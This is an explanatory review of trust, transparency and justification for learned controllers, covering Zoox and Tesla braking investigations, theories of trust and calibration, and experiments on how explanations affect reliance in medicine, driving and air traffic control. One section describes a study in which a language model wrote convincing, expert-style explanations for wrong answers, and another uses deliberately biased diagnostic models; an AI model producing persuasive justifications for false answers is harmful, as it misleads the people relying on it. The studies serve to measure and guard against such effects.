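# Trust, transparency and justifiability of automated decisions in safety-relevant systems

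## What does it mean to trust a learned controller, to see into it and to justify what it does?

Automated decision systems steer vehicles, propose medical treatment and run the heating and power equipment of large buildings. A growing share of them are learned controllers, which choose their next action by a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. In training, a computer adjusts a mathematical function until it reproduces recorded examples or earns a high score. Because a learned controller's mistakes can injure or kill, psychologists, engineers, philosophers and regulators have asked when people are right to rely on one, how much of its workings they need to see first, and what reasons its operator must give the people at risk. They often use the same words, especially "trust" and "transparency", to mean different things, which causes some of their disagreements.

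### A hard stop in traffic

On 24 April 2024, a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was driving itself through Las Vegas with a safety driver aboard when it braked hard for a cyclist alongside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision, the car braked, and the motorcycle hit it. Zoox described both crashes in a chronology it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and conceded that the braking was unnecessarily hard in each case. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the cyclist problem arose when the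 car's own traffic signal had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

A passenger in such a car would want to know whether it will happen again and what, if anything, they can do when it does. The motorcyclist behind, who has little use for an explanation of the software, needs to know how much distance to leave and, afterwards, who is responsible for his injuries.

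NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes an investigation into a pattern of hard braking in a fleet of 258 cars. Investigators obtained data on hard-braking events commanded by the software, using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration to select them. They concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injury. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone such as a cyclist or motorcyclist who has no vehicle body around them.

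A crash investigator wants a record of what the sensors registered, what the software predicted and which component triggered the brakes in one particular event. Sometimes the investigator must first establish whether the automation was running at all. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* covers two cases where this was the question, both involving cars that had stopped on freeways before the impacts.

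### From observation to action

In a programmed controller, an engineer might write a rule to brake if an object lies in the car's path and contact is less than two seconds away. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule, ask why the threshold is two seconds, and perhaps find the person who chose it.

Every controller, programmed or learned, repeatedly receives an observation *o*, such as camera images and the car's speed, and produces an action *a*, such as a brake pressure. The policy, π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. In a learned controller, the policy is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, usually written together as θ, so that *a* = π(*o*; θ). Training means finding values for θ, and there are two main ways to do it.

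Training by imitation uses recordings of people doing the task, which pair each observation with what the person did. The computer adjusts θ to shrink the average gap between the policy's action and the human's. The recordings don't show why the drivers acted as they did. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward *r* after each step. The computer adjusts θ to raise the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the designers penalise collisions heavily and harsh braking lightly, they may well get a car that brakes a lot. This behaviour results from the scoring and the situations that happened to come up in training, without anyone writing a rule such as "brake hard beside cyclists".

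The parameters do not explain why the car acts as it does. Each is a weight that scales one signal inside the network, and the same weight can affect the response to a cyclist, a shadow and a painted line. An engineer who had all the weights could recompute the car's action exactly and still be unable to tell a motorcyclist, in words he could use, why the car stopped.

Researchers have tried two ways to make a learned controller understandable. One is to build an interpretable policy, such as a short list of rules, that is simple enough for a person to follow from observation to action. The other is to keep an opaque policy and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method constructs after the decision. A post-hoc explanation may be clear and plausible but wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason reflects what actually produced the action. The same doubt applies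 to vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output both words and physical actions. Such a model might output a sentence about a cyclist together with a driving path, and the sentence may not reflect what produced the path.

Real vehicles usually combine learned and programmed parts. One common programmed part is a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated safety rule. It can be hard to tell from outside which part failed. In another Zoox recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction", at speeds over 40 mph, of what another vehicle would do. This description of the faulty behaviour would fit a learned predictor or a hand-written one equally well.

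Building control is going through the same change more slowly. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, describe conventional systems as sets of handcrafted rules that technicians commission once and rarely update. Their project BOREALIS uses reinforcement learning to run heating, ventilation and lighting in a university building with irregular occupancy and only partial sensor coverage. Early controllers looked promising in simulation, but the real building differed from the simulation more than the team had expected. A bad decision wastes energy, wears out equipment or makes people uncomfortable, but seldom endangers anyone. Still, the facility manager is legally responsible for safety and comfort, and has to explain failures to tenants or regulators. Because a building warms and cools slowly, the manager has time to ask why the controller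 made a decision and to step in, unlike a motorcyclist in the second before a collision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction and therefore avoid telling him.

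On their account, a party earns trust through its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive, and integrity means keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. For example, a junior colleague may not confess a mistake to a mentor who is expert and scrupulous but feels no attachment to the colleague.

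Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom people see as acting with volition, so it fits machines awkwardly. A braking controller can have ability, but benevolence and integrity belong, if anywhere, to the company that trained it and decides when to recall it. A person who trusts a robotaxi is therefore trusting both a machine and a company, and may have good grounds for trusting only one of them.

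Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines, replacing the three qualities with three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. People can observe a learned controller's performance, but its process is hard to inspect. This is a problem on their account, because trust that depends on a single basis tends to be fragile.

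Lee and See also treat trust as an attitude, whereas the willingness in the 1995 definition is close to an intention. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Reliance, which means acting on the system's output or leaving it in charge, is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it. A workable definition for both traditions is that trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system while exposed to harm if it fails, an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. Trustworthiness is the property of the system, and of those who run it, that makes trust in it warranted.

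Calibration is how well a person's trust matches a system's capability. Lee and See added two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. A rider could have had a fair idea of how good the Zoox car was overall without knowing that a light that had just turned green with a cyclist nearby was one of its weak spots.

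Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the names for reliance gone wrong. Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. (A third term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a task without regard for what that does to human performance.)

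False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the hazard is. As an invented example, suppose that one traffic situation in 10,000 calls for an emergency stop, and that an automatic braking system catches 99 per cent of those but also brakes by mistake in 0.1 per cent of the others. Over a million situations it will make 99 necessary stops and about 1,000 needless ones. So about ten stops in eleven will be mistakes, and will look like malfunctions to the people in the car. Designers can make the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real hazards.

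Appropriate reliance means relying on a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review recent experiments and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people do this. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will get good results without distinguishing good advice from bad, while someone who distrusts a system may have to rely on it anyway. The concept also assumes that a person can decide case by case whether to rely on the system. A robotaxi passenger makes that decision only once, by getting in. A motorcyclist riding behind the car never chose to be exposed to it, and that exposure is not trust.

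Trust can turn out well without resting on good grounds. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) separates the two with a causal test. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability would change the trust. In the paper's example, a well-funded developer may produce a tool with both an attractive interface and a good model. If users trust the tool because of its interface, their trust would survive the model getting worse, so it is unwarranted even while the model is good. The paper turns this test into an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly improve or handicap the system, and measure trust again.

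Running that causal test on a public road would be unethical, though software updates come close to a natural version of it. The test can also count badly calibrated trust as warranted, because a rider's trust might rise and fall with a car's true safety but remain too high throughout. Conversely, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, trust can be at an appropriate level without being warranted.

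Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust needs a stated contract, meaning the behaviour a person is counting on. In Las Vegas, the Zoox car kept a contract not to hit the cyclist but broke one not to stop abruptly in front of following traffic. They distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a person understands the system's real reasoning and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it comes from the system's behaviour under evaluation, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation, which in turn depends on how closely it resembles the conditions of use.

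### Transparency about what?

Transparency means that a stated audience can get true and usable information about a system, its decisions or its safety record. People who call for transparency may want information about any of four subjects.

Information about the design covers the sensors, the training data, the training objective and the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which the makers intended the system. These facts can matter a good deal. For example, *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that complaints of sudden slowing rose when Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone. A crash investigator needs information about one decision, in the form of a log of what the car detected and commanded in the seconds before impact. The safety record covers many decisions and includes how often the fleet brakes hard, how many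 of those events end in a collision, and the distance driven.

The fourth subject is responsibility. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI system. The grandmother would need, among other things, an office responsible for the process (accountability), a practical way to challenge a rejection (contestability) and a way to get an error corrected (redress), none of which full knowledge of the software would supply.

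Phantom braking in France shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for an automated decision. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports a complaint by eleven drivers whose cars, all fitted with automatic emergency braking, stopped without warning. Virgilio's *La frenata fantasma si espande a macchia d'olio* describes the crash that started the affair, in which a Peugeot 208 travelling at 120 km/h stopped on the A40 motorway and the car behind hit it. Over 250 people then reported similar events in cars of several makes. The fault may therefore lie in components or software that several manufacturers buy from suppliers, in which case the make of the car would not settle who is responsible. Although these driver-assistance systems are far simpler than a robotaxi, the Transport Ministry has had to commission an outside technical inquiry.

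A company can be open about one aspect of a system without being open about another. Alglave notes that the chip designer Arm publishes a precise description of how its multiprocessors may behave but reveals nothing about how it builds them. Conversely, a company could release every parameter of a driving policy without telling the public how often its cars crash.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

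An explanation of a decision gives its cause, while a justification gives reasons why the decision, or the use of the system that made it, is acceptable by some stated standard.

The Zoox crashes had an explanation but no agreed justification. Zoox said its software had overreacted to a cyclist in one case and mistaken a passing motorcycle for an imminent collision in the other. This left open whether such errors are tolerable. Zoox told NHTSA that neither issue was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations are rare and the resulting harm is slight. That argument rests on frequency and severity, so it would be just as strong or weak if the company had no idea why the cars braked. In March 2025, Zoox filed a recall "in light of" the regulator's position and to promote transparency, although it had finished replacing the software four months earlier.

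The reverse case is a decision the same regulator made in July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the grounds. There had been 300 reports when the inquiry opened. After Tesla released software updates in early 2022, there were 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The cars had also stayed in their lanes and had not lost enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision. These are reasons for leaving the cars on the road even if no one can explain why a particular car slowed.

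These justifications are also open to challenge, as they should be. Complaint counts include only what owners choose to report. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, complaints rose after news of an earlier Tesla braking recall, so some of the later fall may reflect fading attention. A good record justifies keeping the system in service, but it doesn't show that any particular slowdown was acceptable to the person it frightened. Philosophers disagree about whether it ever could. To justify keeping a system in service, engineers assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

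### The usual chain of claims

Much of the enthusiasm for explainable AI rests on the claims that transparency brings understanding, understanding brings trust, and trust permits deployment. Zech and colleagues argue that an operator who does not trust a building controller will switch it off, so explainability is "a prerequisite for adoption". They base this on experience from two projects and claim no formal empirical method. But they also report that flickering lights or swings in temperature often lead operators to disable a system even after engineers have corrected the fault. In those cases operators lost trust because the system performed badly, and a better explanation might not have helped.

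Each link can fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. Disclosure does not bring understanding if a company releases only a file of parameters, or if its explanation is clear but unfaithful to how the controller works. Jacovi and colleagues observe that even an accurate and simple explanation may leave out what the listener cares about.

The step from understanding to trust is less certain. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a specialised task gains little from following a small decision tree. Someone who understands a bad controller ought to trust it less, and an explanation that made them trust it anyway would be harmful. People can also trust a system without understanding it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which a tool's interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. Experiments on explanations and reliance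 directly test the link between understanding and trust.

According to Alglave, users decide whether to trust a system, and designers can only offer grounds for that trust. But the users of a robotaxi are a small part of the people it can hurt. A company could earn every passenger's warranted trust that the car will carry them safely and still have given the people riding behind it no grounds for trust.

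## Does explaining decisions lead people to rely on a system when they should?

People tend to trust explainable systems slightly more than opaque ones. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 search results, and found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.174 to 0.218, so the average link is very unlikely to be due to chance. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their text, where weak means between 0.1 and 0.3. Explainability is associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

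The results of the 90 studies also vary, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between studies. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37, so in some settings explanations may have almost nothing to do with trust. Atf and Lewis describe one such case in Vienna, where residents used a tool that showed their carbon footprints and explained in detail how it calculated them. The residents liked the detail, but they trusted the tool mostly because they believed it was built by researchers and not by a profit-seeking company.

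Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so even a strong correlation would not show that people relied on the systems appropriately.

### How trust can rise while results fall

Suppose a system gives an operator 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right. When she overrides one, her own decision is right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, she accepts 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, all the recommendations seem more sensible to her, and she accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones.

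| Invented example, 1,000 recommendations | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Right advice overridden, her own decision also correct | 144 | 36 |
| Wrong advice overridden, her own decision correct | 40 | 8 |
| **Correct outcomes** | **904** | **899** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50 | 90 |

She now accepts 94.5 per cent of all recommendations, up from 77 per cent, and would probably report more trust if asked. But she gets five fewer decisions right, which is slightly worse than the 900 she would get right by accepting everything without looking. The number of wrong recommendations she accepts has nearly doubled. If a wrong recommendation can kill a patient, while a mistaken override usually causes only a delay, the harm is much greater than the five extra errors suggest.

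More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right and *h* the operator's accuracy when she overrides. If explanations raise her acceptance of right advice by Δ*a*, her overall accuracy rises by only *p*(1 − *h*)Δ*a*, because she would have got some of those cases right anyway. If they raise her acceptance of wrong advice by Δ*b*, it falls by (1 − *p*)*h*Δ*b*. With the numbers above, the gain is 0.18Δ*a* and the loss 0.08Δ*b*, so acceptance of wrong advice can rise up to 2.25 times as much as acceptance of right advice before her overall accuracy falls. If 99 per cent of the advice were right, it could rise almost 25 times as much. Users' overall accuracy is therefore a weaker indicator of whether they would catch a dangerous error when the system is more accurate.

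Researchers count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 recent experiments in their review used a multi-step procedure, in which participants typically give their own answer, see the system's, and then give a final one. Experimenters can then count how often participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they did the reverse. Where the answer is a quantity, such as a drug dose, a common measure of influence is (final − initial) / (advice − initial). A doctor who first chose 100 units, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5. This score measures only reliance, so experimenters must also know whether 200 units was a good dose to judge whether the reliance was appropriate.

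Raees and Papangelis also recorded the results of attempts to improve appropriate reliance through explanations or other methods. Appropriate reliance improved in seven studies, got worse in five and showed no explicit effect in six. Nearly all the studies used novices, so they are a poor guide to what a trained operator would do.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An explanation is most dangerous when it makes a wrong answer look right. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this effect on 205 people. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written explanations defending the wrong answers, following the same style instructions as for the right ones. Participants rated their trust from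 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference well within chance. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with average trust of 5.76 and 4.47, but this happened in only a fifth to a quarter of cases. Participants also trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones.

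The most persuasive explanations resembled an expert's report, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive. This is a problem for people who design explanations for control rooms or hospitals, because a good designer would also choose a neutral tone and include references.

Fan and colleagues discarded the least convincing explanations before showing any to participants, as an attacker would, so their results describe deliberate deception better than ordinary error. They had no condition without explanations, so they could not measure how much trust the explanations added. Participants rated their trust but never had to act on an answer. On the other hand, the system was wrong three times out of four, which should have made people suspicious, and participants' trust did fall gradually as they caught more errors. People using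 a system that is usually right would have less reason to be suspicious.

Hospital clinicians did no better in an older experiment, even though the explanations they saw revealed the AI model's fault. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, some of which included the model's predictions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

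The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. A normal model with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting in the explanations clearly showed that the models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have looked closely, or may not have realised that a highlighted bone was a warning.

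Highlighting adds little to accuracy even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

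Telling people how accurate a model is may help them as much as explaining its decisions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed throat infections with AI advice. Some saw how accurate the model was, others which symptoms had influenced it, and others similar past cases. All three groups correctly identified 60 to 62 per cent of infected patients on average, compared with 10 per cent when participants used a standard clinical rule. The 10 per cent baseline is so low that almost any competent advice would have helped.

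### Doctors advised on treatment

Treatment often has no right answer, unlike diagnosis, which has one at least in principle. Treatment is also closer to what a controller does, because someone must choose an action and then deal with the consequences. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts still disagree about the best doses. The AI Clinician is a policy for choosing these doses that its developers trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

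Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each on a computer. In some trials the doctors saw only the case. In others they also saw what their peers had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a list of the patient data that had most influenced the AI's recommendation. Compared with doctors who saw only the case, those who saw the AI's doses shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour, and those who also saw the explanation shifted theirs by 85 ml per hour.

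The advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no additional effect. Doctors' opinions of the explanations also did not predict whether they followed the advice, which casts doubt on the many studies that ask users how helpful they found an explanation. Several doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. This problem could last, because a learned policy is valuable partly for picking up patterns that doctors miss, and an accurate explanation of such a pattern may seem implausible to them.

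That experiment could not show whether the doctors were right to follow the advice, because there was no agreed correct dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making some of the advice plainly dangerous. They had 38 doctors do a simulated ward round with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. Four recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. The researchers wrote all the recommendations but told the doctors they came from a system that had performed well on past records.

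The doctors distinguished well, though not perfectly, between safe and unsafe recommendations. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones and 29 per cent of the safe ones. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count, they caught 92 per cent of the unsafe ones. The nurse, following a script, then tried to talk them out of their decisions and succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

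The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once: the effect of the dose on predicted mortality, the five most important pieces of patient data, the three most influential past cases, and how much more future reward the system expected from its chosen dose than from the alternatives. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable eye-tracking data from half of the doctors. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out this difference.

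Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor either. They had already chosen their own dose and most likely noticed that the recommendation was far from it. This comparison worked because the errors were extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. A smaller error would have been harder to catch this way, and a good explanation might have helped.

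*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with the doses chosen by three specialists. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The overall improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the step from 1.01 to 0.89, when the explanation was added, was not. The clinicians went through the three conditions in the same order, with the same cases each time and at least a week in between, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

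The gain in accuracy came mainly from clinicians with one to three years' experience. More experienced clinicians hardly improved, though their confidence also rose. In ten cases, He and colleagues then secretly replaced the explanations with medically senseless ones, made by shuffling the reasons and their weights. The benefit shrank and in places reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians, who were the least able to recognise a bad explanation.

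(He and colleagues had repeatedly corrected their explanation method where it clashed with medical knowledge, which raised the share of reasons that specialists judged fully correct from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent. This made the explanations more sensible, though not necessarily more faithful to what the network was doing.)

### A car that gives the wrong reason

Unlike doctors, passengers in an automated car cannot correct each decision, but almost anyone can see whether the car's account of the road matches the view through the windscreen. For *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues made simulated driving videos in which the car explained its actions aloud and on a dashboard display. They showed 232 people three versions of each scene, in which the driving was safe and identical but the explanations differed. For example, if the car braked for a crossing pedestrian, the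 first version would say so correctly. The second would say the car was braking for a cyclist, and the third would say it was merging right because of a cyclist, getting both the action and the reason wrong.

People were less willing to rely on the car when its explanations contained more errors. Asked whether they would rather rely on the car in that situation or take control, 36.5 per cent chose the car after accurate explanations, 24.3 per cent after explanations that gave a wrong reason, and 16 per cent after explanations that also misstated the car's action. Their confidence in the car's driving fell too, from 5.16 out of 10 to 3.68 and 2.84 respectively, although the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when acting on the mistaken statement would have caused a crash.

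The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it would be reasonable if the explanation came from the same perception system that steers the car, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a worse mistake at the next junction. If a separate program had produced the explanation afterwards, the error would be little evidence about the driving, and passengers would be rejecting a car that drives well because its explanations were poor. Nobody in the experiment could tell where the explanations came from.

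The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 23.6, and they watched short clips at home, where a bad choice had no consequences for them. Because every video had an explanation, the experiment also can't show whether accurate explanations are better than none. It does show that a company takes a risk by adding explanations to a safe car, since barely a third of answers favoured the car even after accurate explanations.

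The effect is the opposite of the one Fan and colleagues found. People penalised false explanations when they could see the road for themselves but accepted them when facing a hard exam question.

### Air traffic controllers and their tools

Air traffic controllers have relied on imperfect software for years. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed UK controllers in two operations rooms and in training, and interviewed 12 of them. The controllers use tools that predict when two aircraft will come too close. One controller recalled a tool where at least half of the flagged conflicts "were never conflicts", and said the skill lay in weeding them out. Another considered 90 per cent of a tool's output "spot on" and had learned where to be careful with the rest.

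Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is strong and weak its "trust contours". It is what Lee and See mean by specificity. The controllers learned it from using the tools and from colleagues, without anyone explaining individual alerts to them. Different shift teams used the same tools in different ways. This evidence suggests that experts can safely use a tool that isn't fully reliable if they know when to doubt it.

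Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that could propose instructions to aircraft, such as a new heading or altitude. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated traffic.

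Hawk follows rules and Falcon uses optimisation; neither agent is a learned controller. Hawk's developers drew its rules from interviews with experts, conversations with instructors and training materials. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Hawk as working through a decision tree, with one set of rules for keeping aircraft apart and another for shortening their routes and getting them to cruising altitude sooner. Falcon looks for the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the traffic in the way, and then plans routes for all of these aircraft together.

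After consulting controllers, the researchers decided that the agents should display the "relevant aircraft" and the agent's plan. The relevant aircraft are those that limit what a chosen aircraft can safely do, given that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. The plan was drawn as lines on the radar picture. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer what it would do next from a list of the instructions it had already given. Both displays concern the traffic, not the software. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a review by Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), similarly found that users mainly need information about a system's results and behaviour, while developers need to know about its internal workings.

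Seeing the relevant aircraft helped controllers find mistakes. In one exercise, Hawk treated a flight called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was gaining on it. The controllers noted that it was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. Knowing this, controllers can discount similar warnings from Hawk, and developers can fix the rule that produces them.

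Hawk also baffled the controllers by continuing to give headings to a flight called AKK8 when, in their view, any competent controller would have let the pilots resume their own navigation. Hawk is an interpretable policy, so an engineer with enough time could presumably have traced the rule responsible, but the controllers could not do this while watching the simulation run. Falcon, by contrast, displayed complete plans for every aircraft concerned, which controllers valued but found "a lot to interpret".

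Controllers' trust depended mostly on whether an agent controlled traffic well by professional standards, which go beyond safety. Procter and Rouncefield explain that controllers also try to give few instructions and get aircraft through quickly. The complaint about AKK8 was that Hawk was "over controlling". One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent even if it is transparent and safe.

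The displays seem to have lowered trust at least as often as they raised it, and for good reasons, which is desirable if the aim is appropriate reliance. But the findings are preliminary, and the participants were watching rather than working. Procter and colleagues did not count how often controllers would have accepted good instructions or rejected bad ones, and a machine-learned controller might be much harder to diagnose from its display than Hawk was.

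### When explanations help

An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Otherwise they have to do the task or take the advice on faith. The clearest positive example is *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), for which Gor, Sung and colleagues organised 24 quiz matches that teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice.

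One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human team correctly said nitrogen, and kept that answer when one agent said carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The agent set out the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so anyone who read the explanation could find the mistake in seconds.

The combined teams beat both the humans alone and the agents alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent of the cases where they could have used one, and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. Players abandoned their own wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so better agents may also have cited more clues. Confidence scores were almost useless for deciding who was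 right when humans and AI disagreed. When one of the two agents agreed with the humans' wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5 per cent of the time.

The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question-writers looked for subjects on which humans and AI have different weaknesses. With newer models, humans would probably have less to contribute.

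In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checking system's verdicts on public claims, along with two source documents they could open. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or call for more research. They rated the documents as the most useful information, whatever else they saw. But they used the documents less when there was a written explanation, and those who trusted the system most relied more on the explanations. A fluent explanation can discourage the checking that would reveal its faults, although participants did turn to the documents when an explanation seemed weak.

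An explanation that is easy to check doesn't help someone who can't recognise an error. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues could see at a glance that a model relied on bone, but most of the loss in their accuracy remained. The users who did well had independent knowledge to compare with the advice, such as a dose they had already chosen in the sepsis simulation or years of practice in the control room. Asking people to commit to their own answer first is an easy way to give them something to compare, but it takes time and loses most of the labour saving that the system was supposed to provide.

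There may be no time for this in a moving car, but explanations can still help a driver who has to stay alert. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safest when the car announced both what it was doing and why. The drivers preferred to hear only why, which is another reason not to choose explanations by asking users what they like.

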